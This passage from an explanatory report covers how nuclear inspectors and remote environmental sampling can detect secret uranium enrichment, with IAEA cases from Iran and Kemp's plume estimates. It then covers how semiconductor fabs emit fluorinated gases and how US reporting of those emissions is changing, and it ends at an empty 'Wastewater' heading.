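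### Centrifuge parts from Pakistan

Iran had bought its centrifuge drawings and components through a secret supply network, now usually named after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The purchases included components for 500 P-1 centrifuges, delivered in the mid-1990s. If those parts had come from centrifuges that Pakistan had used to make HEU, dust on them should match dust on similar parts still in Pakistan.

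Inspectors had taken swipes from all the major imported and Iranian-made components by November 2003, but they needed something to compare the samples with, which Iran could not supply. In 2005, Pakistan provided centrifuge components for the IAEA to sample. That September, the *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* said that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's claim of a foreign origin for "most" of the HEU.

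In November 2005, the IAEA reported that it was still analysing the sources of the low-enriched uranium (LEU) and of some highly enriched uranium (HEU) particles. The LEU was harder to attribute because Iran had admitted making some itself, so there was more than one source. In November 2007, the IAEA still had to examine the role of an Iranian technical university where inspectors had found uranium particles.

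The comparison could show that particles were compatible with a Pakistani source. It could not rule out Iranian enrichment elsewhere, because a site that inspectors never visited would leave nothing in their samples. The samples also could not show when the particles had reached Kalaye or Natanz. Laboratories had no practical way to date such small grains of uranium, so the IAEA relied on Iran's statements, interviews and whatever records it could check.

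Over those two years, the contamination claim, which had looked like a convenient excuse, became the better explanation for most of the HEU. The original sampling was still not a false alarm, because Iran had concealed a centrifuge programme, used undeclared UF6 in it and altered a building before letting inspectors take samples. But anyone who took the HEU particles as proof that Iran was making bomb material would probably have been wrong about where most of them came from.

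### Turquzabad and Fordow

In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Satellite images showed containers leaving the site before inspectors took samples there in February 2019. Laboratories still found particles of processed natural uranium in the samples from the site, which Iran had never declared.

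*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes a major investigation of Iran's undeclared activities that has run since 2019. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The IAEA did not know where the material or equipment had gone, and could not find out by swiping the empty warehouse there. As with Kalaye, outside information had led inspectors to the building, and traces had survived an attempt to clear it.

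Fordow was a declared enrichment plant. Iran had told the IAEA that it was enriching uranium to 60% there, but samples taken in January 2023 contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. The dispute was over whether Iran had reached that level on purpose, not over where the uranium had come from.

Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations while it was starting up the 60% process or changing a feed cylinder. By May 2023, the IAEA had found this explanation consistent with the information available to it and had no further questions at that stage. Even a brief peak in enrichment could leave such particles, and the particles do not show how long the peak lasted or how much uranium the operator collected.

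### Access for sampling in late 2026

Inspectors can't currently take swipe samples at any Iranian enrichment plant. The IAEA sent its newest report, which is confidential, to member states on 13 November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

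According to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the IAEA reported in February 2026 that Iran had given it access to facilities that the bombing had not affected. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran. Since then, it has resumed inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low enriched fuel from Russia. The latest inspection was on 12–15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

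Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November.

Some of the restrictions predate the bombing. The IAEA wrote in its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), that it had lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Iran also stopped applying its Additional Protocol that month. Since then, inspectors have been unable to use the protocol's "complementary access" to visit other sites and locations in Iran. They had needed that kind of access at Kalaye in 2003.

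The IAEA has much more uranium to account for now than it did in 2003. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025, and it does not know where that material is today. If inspectors return, swipe samples from the bombed plants may be hard to interpret because the explosions could have scattered declared uranium of several enrichments across the sites.

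Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never been inside. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network there, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

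## Can an enrichment plant be found from a distance by its releases?

Swipes work because inspectors can touch the surfaces where leaked uranium has settled. If they don't know where a plant is, or can't enter it, they have to look for its uranium in the air, water or soil outside. That is much harder for a centrifuge plant. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who has done much of the published work on the problem, wrote in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) that there was no publicly known way to detect a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

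### How much uranium gets out

Because centrifuge pipework is below atmospheric pressure, uranium escapes mainly where workers open the system. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) traces the releases at Urenco's Capenhurst site to several such jobs. Workers connect and disconnect cylinders at close to atmospheric pressure. They transfer feed to another cylinder before use so that volatile impurities can escape. After enrichment, they melt the product to mix it and take quality-control samples. The pumps that keep the cascades under vacuum also carry some uranium out, and more escapes when workers take the pumps apart for cleaning.

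Filters then remove much of what has escaped. A high-efficiency particulate (HEPA) filter has to capture at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres wide, which are about the hardest size to catch. HEPA filters are unsuitable for very wet air, and two of Capenhurst's three plants heated their feed cylinders with steam. One of those plants sprayed its exhaust with a fine mist of water to wash out the particles, but this method works poorly on those smaller than 0.3 micrometres. The other measured its releases but did not treat them.

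Kemp's figures come from a report that Urenco gave to Britain's Environment Agency, covering periods between 1993 and 2005. They are the first published source terms based on measurements of routine releases from centrifuge plants. A source term is the amount of a substance that a site releases per unit of time, which Kemp divides here by the enrichment work done. The last column of the table applies each rate to a plant doing 4.7 tSWU a year. Kemp's 2008 paper gives this as the work needed to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, enough for one weapon.

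| Capenhurst source | Exhaust treatment | Median release, grams of uranium per tSWU | Release at 4.7 tSWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| E22 plant (1982) | Water spray | 0.021 | 0.10 g |
| A3 plant (1985) | None | 0.0081 | 0.04 g |
| E23 plant (1997) | HEPA filters | 0.00072 | 0.003 g |
| Whole site | Mixed | 0.015 | 0.07 g |

The oldest plant released about 29 times as much per unit of work as the newest. Filters can't be the only reason, because the A3 plant released less without treatment than E22 did with its water spray. Kemp says that the type of centrifuge matters a great deal and that high-performance machines emit far less.

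All of this comes from one well-run site, and Kemp warns that generalising from it could introduce a large systematic error. A secret plant might leak more, because its operators have less practice and poorer machines. But it might leak less if workers seldom have to open a connection, which is possible because making one weapon's worth of HEU a year takes only about 5.7 tonnes of uranium as feed, and that fits into a single standard UF6 cylinder. Habib (2007) calculates in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* that about 1,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's P-2 type could produce this much HEU in roughly 500 square metres.

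Even 0.07 g of uranium can form about 27 billion particles of uranyl fluoride one micrometre wide. If some settle around a vent or a cylinder connection, a swipe has a good chance of picking them up, but wind dilutes the particles in open air.

### Ten kilometres downwind

A standard formula, the Gaussian plume equation, estimates how far the wind dilutes a steady release:

*C* = *Q* / (π *u* σy σz)

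*C* is the concentration at ground level, directly downwind, in grams per cubic metre. *Q* is the release rate in grams per second, and *u* is the wind speed in metres per second. σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread horizontally and vertically, in metres. They are standard deviations, because the equation assumes that the concentration falls away from the plume's centre in a bell curve. The equation also assumes a release near the ground, flat terrain, and no loss of material on the way.

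Spread over a year, 0.07 g is about 2.2 billionths of a gram per second. In a wind of 5 m/s, each metre of the plume therefore contains about 0.45 billionths of a gram. At 10 km in neutral air, meaning air that neither helps nor hinders vertical mixing, σy is about 570 m and σz about 150 m:

*C* = 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ / (3.14 × 5 × 570 × 150) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams per cubic metre

That is just under 2 femtograms, or 2 millionths of a billionth of a gram, in each cubic metre of air.

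Ordinary dust puts much more uranium in the air than the plant would. Average rock in the Earth's crust contains about 1.7 parts per million uranium, and Kemp gives typical dust levels of 4 micrograms per cubic metre in rural areas that aren't dry and 100 micrograms in large cities. Multiplying these gives 6,800 femtograms of natural uranium per cubic metre in the countryside and 170,000 in the city. The plant would add about one part in 4,000 to the rural figure and one part in 100,000 to the urban one, far less than the day-to-day variation in dust levels.

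The conclusion holds even if the source term is far too low. If the secret plant leaked 100 times as much as Capenhurst for the same work, it would still add only about 2.5% to the uranium in clean rural air. Moving closer helps, but even at 1 km, where the plume is roughly 76 m by 38 m on the same measures, the original release rate would produce a concentration of about 50 femtograms per cubic metre, less than 1% of the rural background.

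These concentrations also assume that the sampler is in the best possible spot. At 10 km, most of the plume passes through a strip a little over 2 km wide, while a circle around the plant at that distance has a circumference of 63 km. A fixed sampler would be outside the plume most of the time unless the wind nearly always blew the same way.

Isotope measurements might distinguish the plant's uranium from the uranium in dust. If everything the plant released were 90% enriched, the plume would raise U-235 in clean rural air by about 3%, which a good laboratory could measure. In city air, the increase would be only about 0.1%. The real shift would probably be far smaller, because the product is less than half a percent of the uranium passing through such a plant, and much of the leakage would come from cylinders of natural feed and depleted tails.

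Particle analysis avoids this averaging by measuring particles one at a time, but the analyst first has to find one from the plant. The plume would carry the equivalent of a single particle, one micrometre wide, in about 1,600 cubic metres of air. The same air would also contain at least 6 milligrams of ordinary dust.

### Looking for a molecule

Chemical form can also distinguish a plant's releases from natural uranium. Natural uranium in dust is usually an oxide, whereas the uranyl fluoride left by escaped UF6 comes only from human activity. A detector that responded to uranyl fluoride but not to other forms of uranium would have almost no natural background.

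The hydrogen fluoride that forms alongside uranyl fluoride is no use for finding a plant from a distance. Kemp said in *Explained*, a 2018 MIT News interview, that it disappears as soon as it touches soil, a building or a tree. Uranyl fluoride lasts longer. It doesn't decompose at ordinary temperatures or react with the main gases in the atmosphere, and fine particles in general can stay in the air for 4 to 40 days. Rain may shorten that, since uranyl fluoride dissolves fairly easily in water. In 2008, Kemp could find no measurements of how long it survives outdoors.

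Skrodzki, Burger and colleagues state in *Ultrafast Laser Filament-induced Fluorescence Spectroscopy of Uranyl Fluoride* that observing uranyl fluoride implies an active enrichment plant nearby. But the compound could also come from a conversion plant, which makes UF6.

### Conversion plants as an easier target

Kemp (2008) proposes searching for secret conversion plants. A centrifuge plant is useless without UF6. If the IAEA kept track of all the UF6 that a state declared making or importing, a secret enrichment programme would have to buy its UF6 on the black market or make it in a secret conversion plant. Finding a secret conversion plant would therefore strongly suggest that a secret enrichment plant also existed, even if its location remained unknown.

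Conversion plants should also be leakier, because their pipes carry UF6 above atmospheric pressure. Kemp considered a small one supplying enough feed for one weapon a year. He assumed that the state made up for a shortage of centrifuges by using more uranium, about 12.5 tonnes a year. He took the leak rate from an American plant from the 1960s that had lost about 0.24 g of uranium for every kilogram it processed. He estimated that the conversion plant would release 3.8 kg of UF6 a year, or about 10 g a day. This is more than 30,000 times as much uranium as the release from the centrifuge plant itself, estimated from the Capenhurst figures.

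He then used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a hypothetical release at the airport in Abilene, Texas, with weather records from January 2003. After sixteen days of continuous release, air 200 to 400 km away typically contained between 1 and 100 femtograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre, averaged over twelve hours. When he assumed that particles stuck to the ground ten times as readily, the top of that range fell to about 10 femtograms. The published map shows a somewhat favourable case, since about 70% of the model's results had a less extensive plume.

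A filter collects all the dust in the air, so detection depends on the share of that dust that is uranyl fluoride. In city air with 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, 100 femtograms of uranyl fluoride per cubic metre is one part per billion of the dust. The model predicted this level at about 200 to 300 km. Beyond 400 km, the laboratory would have to detect a tenth of that. In clean rural air, the same 100 femtograms would make up 25 parts per billion of the dust and be easier to find.

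Kemp could not identify a laboratory method that would certainly detect uranyl fluoride in such a dilute and varied mixture, although many methods can detect some substances at one part per billion. The method would have to recognise the whole molecule, and the usual ways of measuring uranium isotopes break molecules apart. He suggested fluorescence as one possibility, since uranyl fluoride absorbs violet and blue light and emits green. Another was a gentle form of mass spectrometry that leaves molecules intact.

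Kemp said the approach might work if such a method could be developed, if his leak rate was reasonable, and if other conversion plants in the region did not produce a background of their own. His 2010 paper gives reason to doubt the leak rate. It reports measured releases from three commercial conversion plants, all far below the 240 g per tonne of uranium that he had used two years earlier:

- Honeywell's plant at Metropolis in the United States, which Kemp calls "notoriously leaky", released 16 g per tonne.
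- Cameco's plant at Port Hope in Canada, which he considers well run, released 3.7 g per tonne.
- Comurhex's plant at Pierrelatte in France released 0.11 g per tonne, though it carries out only the last step of the process.

Concentrations in the model are proportional to the release. A secret plant as well contained as Port Hope would produce about one sixty-fifth of the simulated concentrations, so it could be detected only from closer. Kemp argued in 2008 that a secret plant might resemble the 1960s one more than a modern one, which is plausible for a hurried programme with little experience. But this assumption is a weak basis for a verification system, because a state that knew about the sensors could fit better filters.

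An accident would be much easier to detect. Kemp also modelled a spill of 200 kg of UF6 and found concentrations of at least a billion femtograms (a microgram) per thousand cubic metres some 400 to 800 km away. That is at least 10,000 times the highest typical value for routine releases at 200 to 400 km. But inspectors can't rely on an accident happening. At the American Sequoyah Fuels plant, one cylinder in about 11,600 released its entire contents, and the hypothetical secret plant would fill only about one large cylinder a year. Kemp adds that most American facilities have nonetheless had a cylinder accident, so an inexperienced operator might well have one early on.

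Skrodzki and colleagues have done some work on the missing detection method, using very short, intense laser pulses to make uranyl fluoride fluoresce, with treaty verification as one intended use. Kemp told MIT News that the sensitivity required was still "exceedingly high". He said he would like to build a solar-powered box like a small weather station, with a tamper-proof seal and a fan blowing air over a sensor that detects the bond between uranium and fluorine. If one of many such boxes around a country sent an alert, analysts would use weather data to trace the likely source. If they could narrow it down to a few buildings or city blocks, inspectors could ask to go in, and swipes would become useful again.

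### The legal position

Placing samplers across a country would count as wide-area environmental sampling, which comes under Article 9 of the Model Additional Protocol, the template for each state's own protocol. Under Article 9, a state must give inspectors access to the locations they choose for this sampling or, if it can't, make every reasonable effort to meet their needs at alternative locations (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). This obligation has no practical effect yet because the Board of Governors has not approved the technique.

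The IAEA needs no such approval for location-specific sampling under Article 5, which it can ask to do anywhere in the country. This helps only if somebody has already told inspectors where to look. Kemp said in the same 2018 interview that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme had come from traditional intelligence rather than inspections.

U.S. law sets extra conditions on wide-area environmental sampling. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling*, the president must first report to Congress that the sampling is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activity in a state without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. Other states may well have the same worry, because samplers that can detect a secret enrichment plant might also detect other things that governments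 want to hide.

### What it would cost

In 1999, a group of IAEA member states completed a study of whether wide-area sampling was feasible. Three IAEA officials, Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, summarised it in 2001 in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*. According to their summary, the group considered regions of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres. It assumed a secret programme making either 25 kg of HEU or 8 kg of plutonium a year, estimated what the plants would release, and worked out the greatest distance at which samplers might detect those releases. It generally assumed no known nuclear facilities in or near the region, which removed one of the main sources of confusion.

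The study concluded that air sampling offered the best chance of detection per sample, but that a network could be expensive to run even under the best conditions. Four years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had also expected wide-area air monitoring to be very expensive, and thought sampling rivers and other waterways looked more practical. The two judgements are compatible because one river sample can collect traces from a large area of land, but a plant might release little or nothing into the water.

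The cost of a sampling network depends heavily on the detection distance. If each sampler can detect releases within 10 km, it covers a circle of 314 square kilometres, so a region of 300,000 square kilometres would need nearly 1,000 samplers, even ignoring gaps between the circles and the direction of the wind. With a detection distance of 200 km, the same rough calculation gives two or three. Kemp's proposal to look for conversion plants would therefore make a network affordable if his 2008 assumptions held. A network looking for centrifuge plants directly would need thousands of samplers and would probably still miss them.

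Monitoring costs less if it leaves out places where nobody could plausibly build a plant. Swindle, Pearson and colleagues (2001) took this approach in *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities* because they expected "exorbitant costs" from monitoring large areas in full. But Habib points out that selective coverage can leave gaps in a region that the network supposedly covers. A state that knew which areas the analysts had excluded could build there.

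Another proposal, from the Idaho National Laboratory conference presentation *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024), is to put a collection and analysis laboratory in a lorry trailer. It could gather baseline data at chosen locations and return later to look for changes. This would probably reduce equipment costs and shorten the wait for results, but a trailer can sample only one place at a time and needs roads and permission to use them.

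### Whether anyone has used it

The closest thing to a real case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, a Pacific Northwest Laboratory paper, says the IAEA generally lacked experience with long-range monitoring, except for wide-area water sampling in Iraq. The Additional Protocol did not yet exist, so inspectors relied on the access the ceasefire gave them.

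Finland's radiation safety authority, STUK (1999), later built an automated air-sampling station that staff could supervise remotely, and set up a field trial with Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. By 2001, the IAEA had run a first air-sampling trial around reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and was planning trials around an enrichment plant. None of this had led to routine use by July 2024, when the Idaho presentation still described wide-area sampling as something for the future.

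Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programmes from their traces in the environment. He blamed high costs, limited detectors, uncertainty about the size of the signals, and how easily a state could suppress them. He thought more research could improve the prospects, but that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods because states could take countermeasures.

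Plutonium programmes are easier to detect by remote sampling because reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that barely reacts with anything and is hard to capture. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, estimated that about 50 air samples a day, taken at random locations, could check an area of 10 million square kilometres (slightly larger than China) for significant secret reprocessing with 90% certainty. The same number of samples would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a small plant that separates one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year, and reaching 90% would take about 150. Background again limits detection, in this case the krypton-85 left in the atmosphere by more than seventy years of reprocessing.

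Schoeppner found that a known site is much easier to monitor than an unknown one. Two or three stations in the most frequent downwind directions would be enough to verify that reprocessing had stopped at the plants at Dimona in Israel and Yongbyon in North Korea. The stations could not accurately measure how much plutonium a working plant was separating, because the gas would be too diluted when it reached them and the amount of dilution would be too uncertain.

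## Which chemicals does a chip fab release, and how much?

A large chip fab releases tonnes of fluorinated gas a year, while a small secret centrifuge plant might release less than a tenth of a gram of uranium. The fab also releases wastewater containing fluoride, ammonia, developer chemicals and metals. Companies publish more about the gas than about the wastewater because the gas warms the climate and some regulators make fabs account for it. Most published figures are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on assumptions about what happens inside machines that outsiders rarely see.

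### How plasma makes fluorine reactive

The fluorinated gases that a fab buys hardly react with anything at room temperature. To make them useful, a machine turns them into a plasma, a gas in which an electric field has stripped electrons from some of the atoms. The field accelerates the free electrons, which then break up other molecules when they hit them. With nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), a typical first step is:

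NF3 + e⁻ → NF2 + F + e⁻

Four of the loose fluorine atoms can carry off one silicon atom as a gas:

Si + 4 F → SiF4

Fabs use this reaction to clean the walls of deposition machines, because flakes of build-up would ruin later wafers. Cleaning takes a large supply of fluorine atoms that reach every surface. NF3 works well because its nitrogen–fluorine bonds break easily and it brings no carbon into the chamber. *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018) reports that it yields reactive fluorine far more efficiently than compounds such as C2F6. Many machines break up the NF3 in a separate unit upstream and pipe the fragments into the chamber, a method called remote plasma cleaning. Others create the plasma inside the chamber.

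A fab also has to etch narrow holes straight down, and fluorine atoms alone would etch sideways as well. CF4, C4F8 and CHF3 contain carbon, and their fragments coat the inside of the hole with a thin polymer similar to Teflon. The electric field pulls ions down onto the wafer, where they knock the polymer off the bottom of the hole, so the bottom keeps etching while the polymer protects the sides.

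C4F8 has more carbon per fluorine atom than CF4, so it leaves more polymer. CHF3 also leaves more polymer than CF4, because its hydrogen binds some of the fluorine as hydrogen fluoride. SF6 contains no carbon and supplies plenty of fluorine, so it etches silicon quickly. To etch deep holes, engineers sometimes alternate SF6 with C4F8.

### What leaves the machine

Some of the gas passes through the plasma intact. Fragments of the rest recombine into new gases, mainly CF4, so a fab can emit CF4 without buying any. CF4 is very stable and forms when fluorine reacts with carbon, which can come from another etching gas, the resist or a carbon-containing film on the chamber wall.

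Many fabs send their exhaust through abatement units before it reaches the stack. A typical unit burns the gas with fuel to break up the molecules, then sprays the exhaust with water to capture the hydrogen fluoride. CF4 is the hardest of the common gases to destroy.

US regulators have set default values for each of these steps. The unreacted shares and by-product rates below come from the eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98* and apply to 300 mm wafers, the size that leading-edge fabs use. The destruction rates come from the main rule, the eCFR's *Subpart I—Electronics Manufacturing*.

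| Gas and use | Share left unreacted | CF4 formed per kg of gas used | Share that abatement destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3, remote plasma cleaning | 1.8% | 37 g | 96% |
| NF3, plasma inside the chamber | 20% | 37 g | 96% |
| NF3, etching | 16% | 44 g | 96% |
| CF4, etching | 65% | not applicable | 87% |
| C4F8, etching | 18% | 45 g | 93% |
| CHF3, etching | 37% | 76 g | 97% |
| SF6, etching | 30% | 33 g | 95% |

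For the same amount of NF3, cleaning with plasma generated inside the chamber leaves about eleven times as much unreacted gas as remote cleaning. A fab's emissions can therefore depend more on its equipment than on how much gas it buys.

Arnold and colleagues give atmospheric lifetimes of about 50,000 years for CF4, 500 years for NF3 and 222 years for CHF3, so chemical reactions do not noticeably weaken a plume of these gases before it reaches a monitoring station. But the station also measures gas left from decades of earlier emissions.

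### Calculating a fab's emissions

The standard inventory formula for an input gas is:

*E* = *C* × (1 − *U*) × (1 − *a* × *d*)

*E* is the amount of gas emitted and *C* is the amount used. *U* is the fraction the process consumes, *a* is the share of the gas used in machines connected to abatement, and *d* is the fraction the abatement destroys. A fab calculates *C* from its purchases and the change in its stocks, allowing for gas left in the cylinders it returns.

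Suppose a fab uses 100 tonnes of NF3, all for remote plasma cleaning. The process consumes 98% of it, 90% of the gas goes to machines with abatement, and the abatement destroys 95% of what reaches it:

*E* = 100 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.29 tonnes

By-products need a separate calculation, in which the by-product rate replaces (1 − *U*) and *d* is the destruction rate for the by-product. At 37 g of CF4 per kilogram of NF3, the same cleaning forms 3.7 tonnes of CF4. If the abatement destroys 87% of the CF4 that reaches it, 0.80 tonnes escape:

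*E* = 100 × 0.037 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.87) = 0.80 tonnes

This fab would release nearly three times as much CF4 as NF3 by weight, even though it bought no CF4. The CF4 is a by-product of cleaning chambers with NF3, and the US rule sets the by-product rate to zero if the fab never uses NF3 to clean chambers that process carbon-containing films.

### Why the real figure is uncertain

The formula multiplies the small fractions of gas left after reaction and abatement, so modest errors in its inputs can change the result a great deal. The US version also multiplies *a* × *d* by the share of time that the abatement works properly. If that share is 90% in the example above, NF3 emissions rise from 0.29 to 0.46 tonnes, with no change in the gas used or the chips made. If the fab instead cleans with plasma inside the chamber and leaves 20% of the gas unreacted, emissions rise from 0.29 to 2.9 tonnes.

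The default values for the process are averages over many machines and recipes. The default share of SF6 left unreacted in etching, for instance, is 30% for 300 mm wafers but 55% for smaller ones. Defaults also change as engineers take more measurements. In 2006, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidelines most inventories follow, assumed that etching with one kilogram of the gas C4F6 formed 300 g of CF4. Its 2019 update, still the current version, cut this to about 60 g. Companies keep their recipes secret, so outsiders have little way of knowing how far a particular fab differs from the average.

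Abatement adds uncertainty because a unit that performs well in a manufacturer's test may do worse on a production line. For example, vacuum pumps add nitrogen to the exhaust, and too much of it can cool the flame. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that fabs certify these nitrogen flows, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the flows had no effect on how well the abatement worked and that certifying them would cost tens of millions of dollars (SIA, 2022). Under the current rule, units installed since January 2025 count as working only while they run within the range of conditions their makers certified them for. For older units, fabs have to follow a site maintenance plan.

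Some abatement units also create CF4. Cleaning with NF3 produces a lot of fluorine gas (F2), which can react with the fuel in a burner to form CF4. According to Czerniak, an abatement specialist quoted in Semiconductor Digest, the IPCC's latest guidelines added two newly identified sources of CF4: this reaction and the cleaning of deposition chambers.

The amounts can be large. The US defaults are 0.5 kg of F2 for each kilogram of NF3 used in remote cleaning, and 0.116 kg of CF4 for each kilogram of F2 that reaches a burner of this kind. If all the abatement in the worked example consisted of such burners, they would create another 5.2 tonnes of CF4:

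100 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.116 = 5.2 tonnes

That is more than the cleaning formed. The US rule requires fabs to count this CF4 only for burners installed since January 2025, and they can leave it out if tests show that the burner model converts less than 0.1% of the F2 to CF4. A fab with older burners could therefore follow the rule and still report much less CF4 than it releases.

The US rule also lets fabs measure emissions at the stack, which avoids some of these assumptions. The instruments must be able to detect 20 parts per billion of CF4 or NF3 and 4 parts per billion of SF6. During the test, the fab must be running at 50% or more of its installed capacity, or at 70% or more of its average production rate for the year. The fab uses this short test to calculate an emission factor, which it applies to its gas consumption for the rest of the year, so a later change in recipes or a broken abatement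 unit can still make the total wrong.

These errors do not seem to cancel out across the industry. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best estimate of global NF3 emissions from industry data was about 35% of the amount inferred from atmospheric measurements.

### What one fab declares

The contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries has published a breakdown of 2024 emissions from Fab 7, its plant in Singapore. The company gives the figures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a set period, usually a century. The last column below converts them to approximate tonnes of gas.

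| Gas | Remote NF3 cleaning, tonnes CO2e | Etching and cleaning inside the chamber, tonnes CO2e | Approximate tonnes of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfluorocarbons | 2,694 | 166,977 | 15 to 26 |
| NF3 | 2,817 | 98,719 | 6 |
| Hydrofluorocarbons, such as CHF3 | 0 | 44,496 | 3.6 or more |
| SF6 | 0 | 20,374 | 0.9 |

The conversion assumes that a tonne of NF3 warms the climate as much as 16,100 tonnes of CO2 over a century, and a tonne of CF4 as much as 6,630. The low end of the range for perfluorocarbons assumes they are all C2F6, and the high end assumes they are all CF4. The figure for hydrofluorocarbons assumes they are all CHF3. If GlobalFoundries used a different set of warming values, the masses would probably change by about a tenth. In all, Fab 7 appears to release between 25 and 40 tonnes of these gases a year.

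Etching and cleaning inside the chamber account for 98% of process emissions, measured in CO2e. Remote cleaning, which leaves little NF3 unreacted, contributes less than 2%. Its input gas is NF3, so the perfluorocarbons it emits are by-products.

GlobalFoundries calculated these emissions with IPCC default factors rather than measuring them. The company notes that it counted some abatement units as destroying NF3 even if they do not destroy CF4. This is normal industry practice and reasonable, because NF3 is easier to break up. But anyone who assumed that the same units also removed CF4 would underestimate how much CF4 escapes.

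The fab's activity is hard to infer from these emissions. The 2,817 tonnes of CO2e from NF3 in remote cleaning correspond to about 0.17 tonnes of gas. If 1.8% of the NF3 went unreacted, the US default, the fab would have used about 10 tonnes if it abated none of the exhaust and about 240 tonnes if it abated all of the exhaust at 96% efficiency. The by-product CF4 narrows the range to roughly 11 to 84 tonnes, if every chamber forms it at the default rate. Even with separate figures for each process, an analyst who knew nothing about the abatement could misjudge gas use severalfold.

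Fab 7 does not make leading-edge chips. A leading-edge fab would put each wafer through more steps, which tends to raise emissions, but it may also have better abatement if it is newer.

Declarations for other sites can cover different substances. EPA's *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing* gives permit estimates for two fabs that the memory-chip maker Micron plans to build in Clay, New York. The fabs and their boilers, generators and other equipment would emit 1,410 tons of carbon monoxide, 374 tons of nitrogen oxides and 67 tons of fine particles a year. These amounts are much larger than Fab 7's emissions of fluorinated gases, but any large site that burns natural gas and diesel might release the same pollutants.

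### How emissions grow with production

A fab's gas use depends on how many wafers it processes, how many times each wafer goes through an etching or deposition machine, and how much gas each pass takes. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and etches each one 40 times makes 2 million etching passes, the same number as a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and etches each one 100 times. With similar recipes, both would use about the same amount of etching gas.

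Fabs use some gas on test wafers, which engineers run to check their machines and which don't become finished chips. The US definition of "wafer starts" includes these wafers. Fabs also lose some of the fluorinated liquids that cool the equipment. At Fab 7, these losses added 15,181 tonnes of CO2e in 2024, equal to about 4.5% of the emissions from process gases. They probably depend more on how much equipment the fab has than on how many wafers it processes.

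US regulators use a rougher rule to decide which fabs must report. It uses fixed factors of 0.9 kg of CF4, 1 kg of C2F6, 0.2 kg of SF6 and smaller amounts of other gases per square metre of wafer, with no allowance for abatement. Fabs must report if the calculated total reaches 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, which takes a capacity of only about 1,100 wafers a month, far below that of a commercial plant. The factors are a poor guide to a modern fab's emissions because they include a lot of C2F6, which many fabs have replaced with NF3 for cleaning. They are also applied to a fab's capacity, regardless of how much it produces.

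### US reporting since the 2025 proposal

US fabs above the threshold must report their emissions of each gas under EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began collecting data in 2010. They must also keep invoices for the gas they buy, maintenance records for their abatement equipment and logs of how long it ran.

On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed to end the programme permanently for 46 categories of facility and to suspend reporting until 2034 for most of the oil and gas industry. Manufacturing Dive counts 47 categories in total, including electronics manufacturing. According to EPA (2025), no industry would have to submit data for 2025 under the proposal.

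EPA has not yet made the cuts final, but it has postponed the next reports twice. Fabs had to submit their 2025 data by 31 March 2026. In February, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October. The agency told Manufacturing Dive that the delay would do no harm because the programme had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". On 8 October, EPA issued another rule that moved the deadline to 10 March 2027. EPA said in *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026) that it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal, and that the delay would let industries benefit from any changes it made for the 2025 reports.

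US fabs must therefore still report, but the latest year they have had to file for is 2024. If EPA adopts the proposal before March, there may be no official figures for 2025, and outsiders would have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The loss would be limited for AI chips, because manufacturers make most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, which the programme does not cover. The programme may matter more as an example of what a government can require fabs to record.

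### Wastewater

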